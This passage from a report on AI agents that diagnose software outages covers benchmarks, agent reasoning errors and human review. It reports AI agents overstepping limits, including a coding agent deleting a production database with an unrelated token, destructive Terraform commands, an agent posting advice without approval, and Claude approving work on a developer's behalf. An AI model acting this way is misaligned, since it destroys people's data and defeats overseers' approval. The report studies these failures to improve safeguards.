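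*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) applies the idea to data pipelines, which process business data in stages. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million, because an earlier stage used the previous day's exchange rates. One agent traces the error back through the payments, while another reads only the final figure and a log, then guesses the same cause. Seven commercial models named the right cause in 48% of cases on average. On average, 18% of a model's right answers were lucky guesses, meaning the agent had inspected less than half of the evidence path. This standard is more lenient than full closure, so the 18% isn't evidence that these models did better than GPT-5 did on Cloud-OpsBench.

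The harness that organises an agent's work affects how much evidence the agent collects. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several harnesses with a limit of 50 diagnostic queries. On the train-ticket system, switching from the simple agent to Codex raised evidence closure from 0.38 to 0.81 and joint accuracy from 0.55 to 0.67. Codex also used about 60% more text per case. OpenCode, another coding harness, used more text than Codex but scored lower on both measures.

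Giving agents examples from past incidents had mixed results. When three models each received three successful investigations of incidents with similar symptoms, average joint accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the shop but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on the train-ticket system. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past success may lead an agent to the wrong one.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

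Agents often overlook a component that stops receiving requests and produces no errors. In one RCAtlas case, Kubernetes stopped connecting an inventory service to its pods, so requests from the shopping-cart service were refused. The cart produced many errors, while the inventory service produced none. One specialised agent, whose procedure didn't include reading the logs, blamed the cart. Another followed the chain of calls from the alert but stopped at the cart, because it looked only at calls that services had received. A statistical method that searches for rising metrics ranked the inventory's falling request count 372nd of 373. The three simple harnesses found the cause in the cart's log, which recorded refused connections to the inventory.

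Wang and colleagues saw the same mistake when they read a selection of failed investigations. Some agents treated an empty list of pods, or missing logs from a crashed component, as a lack of evidence instead of a clue. Others focused on the noisiest symptom, such as errors at the website's front page. Others kept to their first plausible idea after checking one abnormal pod, or continued querying after seeing decisive evidence. Some agents created false evidence, for example by testing a connection on the wrong port, which causes a real connection failure that looks like part of the outage.

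In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such reasoning errors from difficulties in handling data. They gave six open-source models a list of alerts that ordinary software had already extracted, and a map of how the system's parts depend on one another. Mistakes therefore could not come from badly written search code or an overlooked file. The agents had to name the faulty component, the fault type and the path along which the failure spread. The researchers derived 16 common reasoning failures from 48,000 simulated runs, and a language model then labelled these failures in the agents' written reasoning.

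Researchers disagree about how much a better model helps. Taeyoon Kim and colleagues ran the whole OpenRCA benchmark with five models and sorted the failures into twelve types. According to Gopal and Krishnan's summary of the study, the most common types persisted in both weak and strong models, and better prompts alone did not remove them. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agents' shared design. In RCA-Agent, the part that plans the investigation receives only summaries from the part that runs the code, not the data itself, which is a plausible weakness.

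Bi and colleagues' results suggest that the model also matters a great deal. RCA-Agent scored 32% with GPT-6 Luna and 63% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The two studies' findings are compatible, since a stronger model can make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Both also imply that a team shouldn't expect a model upgrade to fix an agent whose procedure skips the logs.

### Extracting the evidence before reasoning about it

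EviRCA addresses this by using ordinary code to find the anomalies and the language model only to interpret them. The code works out what is normal for each metric over the whole day, then applies a test suited to that metric. For example, a metric that usually stays near zero must exceed a minimum size as well as change sharply, because otherwise a tiny rise from zero would count as a fault. An anomaly must also last for several consecutive measurements.

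The code searches logs and traces in a similar way, because a fault may not appear in the metrics. A memory shortage, for instance, can show up as a burst of log messages about reclaiming memory. The code writes an evidence card for each anomaly, listing the component, the type of resource, the start time, the supporting metrics and possible reasons. If several pods on the same machine slow down together, the code writes a card for the machine. The model then reads the cards through a few read-only tools and chooses the root cause. It never writes code or sees the raw files, but it can request a summary of a metric or a sample of a log.

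On OpenRCA, this raised the share of complete answers from at most 15.2%, for earlier agents using the same models, to between 40.6% and 43.9%. It also used 15 to 26 times less text and ran 3 to 20 times faster. The earlier agents had solved almost none of the hardest cases, which ask for the component, reason and time together.

Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude from the remaining failures that the main difficulty is judging evidence, because the code had usually found the evidence. Other results support this. In Gopal and Krishnan's test, the faulty component showed abnormal metrics in 69 of 70 cases, but most answers were still wrong. When Bi and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.1 Sol, the agents examined the faulty component in two to five more cases per hundred, but named it correctly in 14 to 18 more.

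Giving a model evidence selected by code may not always be best. In RCAtlas, a single prompt containing such evidence scored 3 to 10 points below the SQL agent and Codex with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and about 8 points below both with GPT-6 Luna. Unlike EviRCA, however, the single prompt allowed no follow-up questions. Bi and colleagues did not test EviRCA, because it needs a handwritten description of each system. That requirement may make it better suited to a team with a stable system than to one whose services change every week.

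### Answers scored by their wording

Some benchmarks ask for the cause in free text, which is closer to how an agent reports to an engineer but harder to score. Tran and colleagues used incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. Engineers wrote these reports after the incidents, so the researchers edited the summaries to remove sentences that revealed the cause or the remedy. The models had to write the root cause and suggest a mitigation from an account of the incident instead of telemetry.

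Many studies score such answers by their similarity to the engineers' text. Riddell and colleagues warn that this can hide partly wrong diagnoses. For example, in the iLert outage, an overly broad network policy cut a service off from its database. Suppose the reference answer is "A network policy stopped the metrics service from reaching its database", and the score is the share of its 11 words that appear in the agent's answer.

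| Agent's answer | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A network outage stopped the metrics service from reaching its database | Wrong | 10/11 (91%) |
| A problem with the metrics service and its database | Too vague to act on | 6/11 (55%) |
| The new access rule was too broad and blocked queries for customers' figures | Right | 1/11 (9%) |

The wrong answer scores highest because it repeats the symptom, which any agent can read in the alert, and changes only the word that identifies the cause. Scoring by meaning would be fairer to the third answer, but could still rate the first one highly because it concerns the same service and the same failed connection. Having the agent choose from a fixed list of components and faults avoids the problem, but an engineer doesn't have such a list during an outage.

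### How benchmark faults differ from real incidents

Benchmarks are easier than production in several ways. Agents on Cloud-OpsBench are told that there is exactly one fault and that its type is on a given list. The benchmark includes a case only if the recorded data contains all the evidence needed to confirm the cause. OpenRCA gives agents the correct half-hour to search and the number of root causes. Real incidents can involve several simultaneous faults, missing telemetry or a cause that began days earlier. Some alerts occur when there is no fault.

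Small test systems also make the cause easier to guess. RCAEval, one of the datasets in RCAtlas, injects faults into only five services per application. An agent that knew which five could guess correctly 20% of the time without looking at the data. Bi and colleagues reduce this advantage by making agents choose from all the components.

In other ways, benchmarks are harder than production. Injected faults often have no history. For example, a network delay that a testing tool creates leaves no deployment record or pull request. None of Cloud-OpsBench's 12 tools lists recent releases, so an agent can't check what changed just before the failure. An agent in production may also have runbooks and past incidents to consult, and can ask a colleague. It doesn't need to give the fault's start time to within a minute, as some benchmarks require. Benchmarks can also inject a new, unrelated fault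 every 27 minutes, which is more often than most production systems have them.

OpenRCA's telemetry comes from enterprise systems, and Huang, Lyu and colleagues describe its cases as real-world, but Gopal and Krishnan treat the market system's failures as injected faults in their audit. For their own industrial data, Huang, Lyu and colleagues took the correct answers partly from on-call engineers' feedback. Those incidents are more realistic, but their labels are less certain, because an engineer can be wrong about a cause and there is no record of an injected fault to check against. Meta's agent identified the exact cause in 45% of scored production incidents, far below the best RCAtlas scores. That gap doesn't measure how much harder production is, because Meta asked for more than the name of a component.

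Some of the strongest current models have no score on these tests. Bi and colleagues could not afford to run Claude Fable, Claude Opus or Gemini 4 Argon, and they tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol only on naming the faulty component. Wang and colleagues tested older models; those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cloud-OpsBench therefore provides no evidence on how often the leading models of autumn 2026 can confirm the causes they name.

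## What happens when a wrong diagnosis is acted on in production?

Acting on a wrong diagnosis can waste a few minutes or destroy a company's database, depending mostly on the action. Alex Palcuie of Anthropic gives an example near the less harmful end. Claude keeps attributing one type of outage to a shortage of servers, when the servers have lost a cache, a store of results they would otherwise have to recompute.

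A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. To avoid processing that text again for every token, the servers process the prompt once and keep the intermediate results in a cache. According to Palcuie, this cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When it breaks, the servers have to reprocess many prompts from the beginning, which takes computing power that Anthropic has not set aside.

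Palcuie's graphs show requests roughly doubling when errors appear, and both falling later. Each time he asks for the cause, Claude answers that demand has risen and that Anthropic needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instruction file helps with this type of outage, but he says Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others. He also thinks a new colleague would believe Claude immediately.

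Adding servers is a poor remedy for a lost cache. To take invented numbers, suppose the cache normally saves 80% of the work of processing prompts, so the servers do 20 units of work instead of 100. If they lose the cache, their work rises fivefold, although users are sending no more prompts than before. Anthropic would need five times its usual capacity for this work to get through the outage by adding servers. The table compares this remedy with three others and shows what each would do if demand really had risen.

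| Action | If the servers have lost the cache | If demand has risen |
|---|---|---|
| Add servers | Errors may fall if there are enough new servers, but the cache stays broken | Removes the shortage |
| Restart servers | Clears any cached results that remain, so the work increases | Removes capacity at the busiest time |
| Turn away some requests | Gives engineers time, at some users' expense | Protects the service until more servers are ready |
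| Repair the cache | Removes the extra work | Achieves nothing, because the cache is working |

An engineer can't tell from the graph which column applies, because load and errors rise together in both cases. The engineer can find out by checking how many prompts users are sending and how much of the text the cache supplies. If users are sending the usual number of prompts but the cache is supplying far less text than usual, the engineer should repair the cache.

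### How a wrong diagnosis causes harm

The most common harm is probably time spent on the wrong fault. Experienced engineers lose time this way too, as an outage at Microsoft in November 2026 suggests. Gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, the company's email service, stopped responding under load. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* puts the start of the disruption at 16:20 UTC. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft did not determine until 19:20 that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a spike in traffic. The company ruled out any involvement of AI tools.

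Adding servers might have made little difference here too. The cause was a defect in the gateway software, and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July fix for another problem. An agent that looked only at changes in the hours before the outage would have found some servers out of use and a shift of traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat service. Both contributed, but reversing them would have left the defect in place.

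A mitigation can also add a second fault. As Microsoft's gateway servers failed, its systems automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Moving the traffic spread the outage, though it is a sensible response when the other servers are healthy and have room. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares putting agents on call to automating a control system, and expects incidents stranger than those seen so far. A fix can cause a second fault even when the diagnosis is correct. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that some patches for security flaws found by AI have caused system failures.

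Some actions destroy the evidence engineers need to find the real cause. In the Datadog incident, a burst of abnormally large messages used up a service's memory. If an engineer had blamed a general backlog and emptied the message queue, the crashes would have stopped, but the large messages would have been deleted too, and nobody could have found out who was sending them. Restarting a program can also destroy evidence, because it clears whatever the program held in memory when it failed.

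Other actions hide a symptom without fixing its cause. If Anthropic added enough servers to make up for a broken cache, the alert would stop, and the team might not notice the cache until it caused a larger outage. Changing the alert itself is riskier. Somarouthu writes that the Kiro team's agent increasingly drafts repairs that a person must review, including new alarm thresholds. If an agent wrongly concluded that an alarm was too sensitive and the reviewer agreed, the next real failure might not trigger an alert.

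The worst outcome is an irreversible change, such as deleting data that has no other copy. Disclosing data is also irreversible, since revoking access doesn't remove what people have already read.

### When a check is worth the delay

Checking a diagnosis during an outage takes time while users are waiting. A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a diagnosis is right with probability p, and acting on a wrong one wastes h minutes. A check takes v minutes and catches a fraction c of the wrong diagnoses.

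Acting immediately costs (1 − p) × h minutes on average. Checking first costs v + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × h, because the check takes time and some wrong diagnoses still get through. Checking is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − p) × c × h > v

If a diagnosis is right 70% of the time and a five-minute check catches 80% of errors, the check prevents a wrong action in 24% of cases (0.3 × 0.8). It therefore saves time on average if a wrong action wastes more than about 21 minutes (5 ÷ 0.24).

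| Wrong action | Cost if wrong (h) | Average time saved by checking | Time spent checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service that didn't need it | 2 min | 0.5 min | 5 min | No |
| Roll back a healthy release | 30 min | 7 min | 5 min | Yes |
| Cause a 13-hour outage | 780 min | 187 min | 5 min | Yes |

Trying a restart and seeing whether the errors stop is quicker than checking the diagnosis first, provided the engineer has saved the logs. If an action could cause a 13-hour outage, checking first saves time on average unless the diagnosis is right more than 99.2% of the time. None of the diagnosis agents in the published tests comes close to that accuracy.

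The calculation uses the same p for every diagnosis, but an engineer can often tell which diagnoses are more likely to be right. On the Cloud-OpsBench shop, for example, GPT-5 was right 90% of the time with complete evidence and 54% without it. With the same five-minute check, the break-even point is about 63 minutes for diagnoses with complete evidence and about 14 minutes for the others.

Using an average for h can also mislead a team. Suppose that of 100 wrong actions, 99 lose five minutes each and one loses 13 hours. The average is 12.75 minutes, which is below the 21-minute threshold, so a team that applied the formula to all its actions together would never check any of them. If it sorted the actions by the harm they could do, it would check the dangerous one and skip the rest.

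Checks also make mistakes of their own. If a check wrongly rejects a share r of correct diagnoses, and each rejection delays the repair by d minutes, the condition becomes:

(1 − p) × c × h > v + p × r × d

If r is 10% and d is 30 minutes, the threshold rises from 21 minutes to about 30, so an overcautious reviewer can slow recovery even while catching most wrong diagnoses.

The formula also gives every minute equal weight, although an hour of one engineer's time matters much less than an hour of total outage. Permanent data loss has no natural value in minutes, so a team has to decide how much delay it will accept to prevent it. It is also hard to measure c. A reviewer who looks at the same misleading graph as the agent will probably catch few of its errors, however long the review takes.

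### The AWS outage of December 2025

The 13-hour outage in the table hit part of Amazon's cloud business in mid-December 2025, after engineers used Kiro, the company's coding agent. AWS disputes how much Kiro contributed. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. GeekWire covers both the newspaper's report and Amazon's reply, and *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) gives more detail.

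| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the outage | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | An employee's misconfigured access controls |
| Who was in control | Engineers let the agent make changes without intervening | Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts |
| The role of AI | AI tools had been involved in two disruptions within months | A coincidence; any developer tool could have caused it |
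| The other disruption | It involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | It did not take place within AWS |

Both sides agree that an outage in December affected a tool for tracking cloud spending. Amazon says the outage affected only this tool, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to GeekWire, the region was in mainland China. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

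The two explanations of the cause can both be true. In a statement reported in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That explains how a tool working with the engineer's access could delete so much, but not why Kiro would choose deletion. Amazon didn't mention the deletion in its public statement. The accounts of human control are harder to reconcile. Kiro may request authorisation by default, and the engineers may have given it in advance or approved the step without seeing what it would delete, but neither side has said that this happened.

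It is also unclear whether Kiro's diagnosis was wrong. Nobody has said publicly what problem the engineers asked it to solve. Kiro may have misidentified the fault, or identified it correctly and chosen a far too drastic remedy. The Decoder says Amazon posted a postmortem internally, which would probably settle the question, but the company has not published it.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

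More is known about a deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, because both the company and its hosting provider, Railway, have written about it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account while the data was still missing, and Railway published its own after recovering the data.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It needed an API token, a password that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete the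 production database with a single command, which Crane says took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had records of. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway gives the same account of the token and the command. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that a deletion made through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, while one made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

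Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token and the backups. Crane says Railway's customers had no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the website didn't make the choice obvious and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane also believed the backups had disappeared with the database, because Railway's documentation says wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the command had only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Crane got his data back, which supports Railway's account of the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his message of 27 April confirming the recovery.

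News coverage often featured the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The reply fits the other facts, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation, and the explanation may not match the process that produced the action. The evidence for the command and the token is much stronger because Railway confirmed both.

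The agent may well have been right that the credentials didn't match, but it made a disastrous mistake about which system the volume belonged to. It would have caught this by looking up which services used the volume, which would probably have taken less than a minute.

### Other cases in 2026

The most useful published postmortem is *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev. In February 2026 he lost the online course site DataTalks.Club and two and a half years of students' work. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases according to a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages.

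The loss happened in several steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the production system as missing and began to build a second copy.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates. Claude began deleting them one by one.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that Claude had put the old file in place of the current one.
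4. Claude then proposed a single Terraform command to destroy everything on the list, since this would be "cleaner and simpler". The list now described the production system.

The diagnosis was correct throughout, because the duplicates existed and needed to be removed. The proposed command might also have been safe before step 3. By the time Claude ran it, the state file had changed, and neither Claude nor Grigorev checked its new contents. Replacing the file had also removed the record of which resources were new. AWS found a database copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

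Grigorev blames himself for leaving such commands to an agent. Claude had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course site, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Two later cases resemble these, although the evidence for them is thinner. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production system for a test system and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data. The other case comes from a now-deleted Reddit post. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, a developer asked Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the originals. When the agent cleared the folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also damaged the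 stored history that the developer could have used to recover them.

In the four deletions outside AWS, the agent was wrong about what its command would affect. Three agents mistook a production system, or a list of its parts, for something disposable, and the fourth mistook links for copies. Diagnosis benchmarks end once the agent has named a cause, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can predict what a command will affect.

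All of the deletions involved general coding agents, not products sold as AI SRE, and none happened during the diagnosis of a live outage. They are still relevant because some teams, including Anthropic's and Kiro's, use the same kind of coding tool to investigate outages.

A case at Meta is closer to an engineer following an agent's diagnosis. The Information reported that an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the colleague's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the employee acted on the flawed advice, which exposed large amounts of company data to engineers not authorised to see it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the exposure, which included user data, lasted almost two hours. Meta gave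 the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled". The agent only wrote a forum post, so even an agent that can't change a system can contribute to a serious incident if someone follows its advice without checking it.

These cases don't show how often wrong diagnoses cause harm, since people report disasters far more often than mistakes they caught in time. One survey suggests that wrong diagnoses are common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that the debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 93% said an AI hallucination, meaning an invented or baseless statement, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a root cause. Undo sells tools for finding such causes, so the result suits its business. The survey result also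 doesn't show how often this happened at each company, or whether anyone acted on the diagnosis before noticing the error.

### How wrong diagnoses persist in an agent's memory

A wrong diagnosis can also do harm long after the incident. Many teams let their agents search old postmortems, or add lessons from past incidents to the agents' instructions. If a postmortem or lesson contains a wrong diagnosis, an agent may repeat it in a later incident, and the record of that incident then appears to confirm the old one.

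Suppose a company has ten outages in which load and errors rise together. Five come from real demand and five from a lost cache. Its agent blames a shortage of servers each time, and nobody reviews the postmortems. The agent is right half the time, but the archive attributes all ten outages to a shortage of servers. In the eleventh such outage, the agent can cite ten precedents, and an engineer who checks its answer against past cases will find the same ten. If engineers had corrected the five wrong postmortems, the archive would give the agent a reason to check the cache.

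A wrong diagnosis is harder to detect when the mitigation appears to work. Suppose engineers add servers while the cache is refilling by itself. The errors stop, and the team credits the new servers in the postmortem. The recorded sequence of events is accurate, so a reviewer would have to look at the cache's measurements to find the mistake.

Palcuie uses Claude to draft postmortems from chat messages and meeting transcripts. He says the drafts are readable, convincing and about 80% right, but Claude settles too quickly on one root cause when most incidents have several. The drafts also can't include what nobody wrote down, such as why the team never tested its backup database. He urges engineers to review a draft before sharing it, because he has seen unreviewed documents spread through a company until people lost track of what had happened. He warns that feeding such documents back to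 the agent will make its output bad too.

His team tells Claude to leave a note for a human wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a postmortem as official until someone has resolved every note. This helps with gaps that Claude recognises, but it may not help with the lost cache, because Claude seems to offer the server explanation without doubt and so may never mark it for review.

An error can spread quickly in the Kiro team's system because it stores each correction from an engineer and adds it to every later session. It also condenses closed tickets into an archive that the agent searches first. The part that collected lessons once accepted any waiting text, so it stored raw ticket comments as lessons. During an incident, engineers write down guesses, questions and abandoned ideas. A comment such as "looks like we're out of capacity" is useful in that conversation, but as a permanent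 instruction it could misdirect later investigations of unrelated failures.

In another failure that Somarouthu describes, the agent repeated one outdated line of documentation in several tickets. The Kiro team has since made fixes, and its agent now also corrects the documents that caused such errors. A correct edit removes the source of the error, but a wrong one adds an error to a document that engineers use to check the agent's work.

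Even an accurate lesson can cause errors if the agent applies it too widely. A rule to suspect the cache whenever load and errors rise together would help in Palcuie's outages, but it would mislead the agent when demand really has risen. Examples of past incidents had a similarly mixed effect on Cloud-OpsBench. A record is safer to reuse if it includes the measurement behind the conclusion, such as the fall in the share of text that came from the cache, so the next investigator can repeat it before relying on the conclusion.

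## Does human approval catch the agent's mistakes?

Human approval catches some of an agent's mistakes, but probably fewer than most teams expect. In the most informative experiment with software developers, reviewers kept most of an AI system's comments and focused mainly on the parts of the code it had commented on. In other fields, people often followed AI advice that was wrong. None of the experiments below had engineers approve a diagnosis during a live outage, so applying their results to on-call work requires caution.

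### Why an approval step can fail

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors, summarises two kinds of error that research on automation bias distinguishes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an engineer rolls back a healthy release because an agent recommended it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when an engineer merges vulnerable code because the agent reported nothing. An approval step can prevent only errors of commission, because there is nothing to approve when the agent misses a flaw.

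The approver also tends to see only the evidence the agent selected. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, tested Codex by asking for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found refused connections in the logs of a checkout service and traced them to the restart of another program 74 minutes earlier. An approver who looked up the log entries and the restart would presumably have found both. To discover the mistake, the approver would have had to check whether anything was still failing, and nothing in Codex's account suggested a need for that check.

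Good writing no longer helps an approver tell careful work from careless work, because a language model can write as clearly about a flaw that doesn't exist as about a real one. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) observes that well-written vulnerability reports often used to come with careful analysis and reproducible findings.

A good track record makes people less likely to check. If 95% of an agent's proposals are right, a team has about a 36% chance of seeing 20 good proposals in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and after such a run a careful check may feel like wasted effort. A team can't tell from the approval rate that people have stopped checking, because an engineer who catches every mistake still approves 19 out of 20 proposals on average, only one fewer than an engineer who approves everything unread. Microsoft's advice to automate the patterns that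 a team always approves therefore depends on whether the approvers were really checking.

During an outage, the engineer is under pressure to check the agent's diagnosis quickly because users are waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment without that pressure, in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a diagnosis during an incident also takes extra work, because the engineer can approve it with one click but must otherwise find the cause alone.

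### Bainbridge's argument from 1983

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem for operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often considered operators unreliable and tried to replace them, but left them the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate. Operators also had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed.

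Someone who takes over a failing plant needs more skill than usual, because the situation is abnormal. But people lose skills that they don't use, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know its current state, and manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. An engineer woken by an alert at night has to judge the agent's summary without that preparation.

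Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people monitoring a display on which very little happens can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could likewise start clicking "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

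Bainbridge's most basic objection is that the operator may be unable to check the system's decisions. A company installs an automatic system because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because the operator can't repeat the work in time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

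This objection only partly applies to diagnosis agents, because checking a diagnosis is often much quicker than reaching it. In the Cloud-OpsBench case with the wrong database port, an engineer could have confirmed the fault by looking up one number. Checking is much harder when a diagnosis depends on comparing thousands of log entries, because the engineer must either repeat the comparison or trust it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also cautions that Bainbridge's evidence comes from industrial settings and predates modern AI, so it applies to code review only by analogy.

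### How the argument applies to incidents

*The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk by J. Paul Reed at the QCon San Francisco software conference, applies Bainbridge's argument to software incidents. Reed coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime. He points out that automation has often acted before the engineer arrives, so the engineer has to work out both the original fault and what the automation did about it. He compares this to an autopilot that compensates for a faulty rudder until it reaches its limit and switches off, causing the plane to veer suddenly to one side.

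Responders rely on a colleague's tone to judge how sure the colleague is about a suggested cause. They also lose this clue with an AI system, which Reed says sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

He illustrates the problem with incidents that other practitioners have shared, without naming the companies. In one, a developer asked Claude to add a translation and to confirm before changing the wording. Claude handed the work to a second agent, then told that agent the result looked perfect and could go into the code, and an incident followed. The approval requirement was only an instruction, so nothing stopped Claude from giving approval on the developer's behalf.

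In another incident, a team was running two versions of a service, one written in Java and one in Go. The Go version left some data untagged because it did not handle a rare case. Responders asked an AI tool to copy the relevant feature from the Java version, and the new code caused a second incident. The code had no unit tests (small automatic tests of individual functions) because nobody had asked for them. The responders had used AI because they didn't know Go, so they also struggled to review the code.

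Approval gives little protection if the approver can't read the code. Reed estimates that the AI-written code made this multi-day incident two to three times as long, though he admits he can't prove it. He is sure that the incident coordinator would have looked for someone who knew Go if they had known about the AI code. He therefore asks responders to tell the coordinator whenever they use AI, and what for.

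### Experiments with developers and security analysts

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI review changes what a human reviewer does. The 29 participants had a median of 10 years' programming experience, and 28 worked as professional developers. The researchers planted 48 defects in 12 small programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Participants reviewed programs with no help, with a review from ChatGPT Plus (then running GPT-4), or with a review that pointed out every planted defect. The researchers had written this last type themselves but told participants it was generated automatically. The researchers compared 24 reviews from each condition.

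| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted defects found in a typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Participants kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. Many of the issues were valid, so keeping them wasn't necessarily a mistake, although two outside developers rated the issues less serious than the planted defects. More worryingly, the participants added little to ChatGPT's reviews. The reviews already contained 42% of the planted defects on average, and developers without help found about half. If the participants had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reported about 71% in total. They reported only 50%, so they seem to have searched less in places that ChatGPT hadn't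 mentioned.

The AI reviews saved no time either, even when they listed every planted defect, because participants had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Bainbridge cites an older study in which computer assistance made operators perform worse, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Newer models would find more than 42% of such defects, and the results with a complete list suggest that this would help reviewers. But if reviewers still look mainly at the code the model flags, they are unlikely to find the defects it misses. The experiment is weaker evidence about complex vulnerabilities, because it used programs of at most 528 lines and most of the planted defects concerned how easy the code was to maintain.

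Explanations that developers like may not improve their judgement. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain static analysis warnings. In a preliminary study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether warnings were real, using both an early version of the tool and Qodana, an ordinary static analysis product.

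Participants rated the AI tool's explanations clearer than Qodana's (4.45 versus 3.45 on a six-point scale), and 13 of the 20 preferred the AI tool, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. The ten who started with the AI tool classified 52% of warnings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. The corresponding figures for the other ten were 30% and 24%. The early version of the AI tool also sometimes explained a false positive as though it were a real vulnerability.

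Johnson and colleagues then gave the model access to the project's code and to the rule behind each warning, and linked its explanations to the data flow the analyser had reported. In an experiment with 24 participants, the odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times as high with the new version as with the previous one. Participants were not measurably better at telling real warnings from false ones, though the researchers regard this result as inconclusive. They also did not trust the new explanations more. In interviews, they said they relied on their own reading of the code and valued the links for taking them to it quickly.

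Records of daily work can't show how often approvers are right. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant, and its reasoning influenced their conclusions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the assistant was correct. A team that scores its diagnosis agent by how often engineers approve its answers has the same problem.

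### Experiments in medicine and other fields

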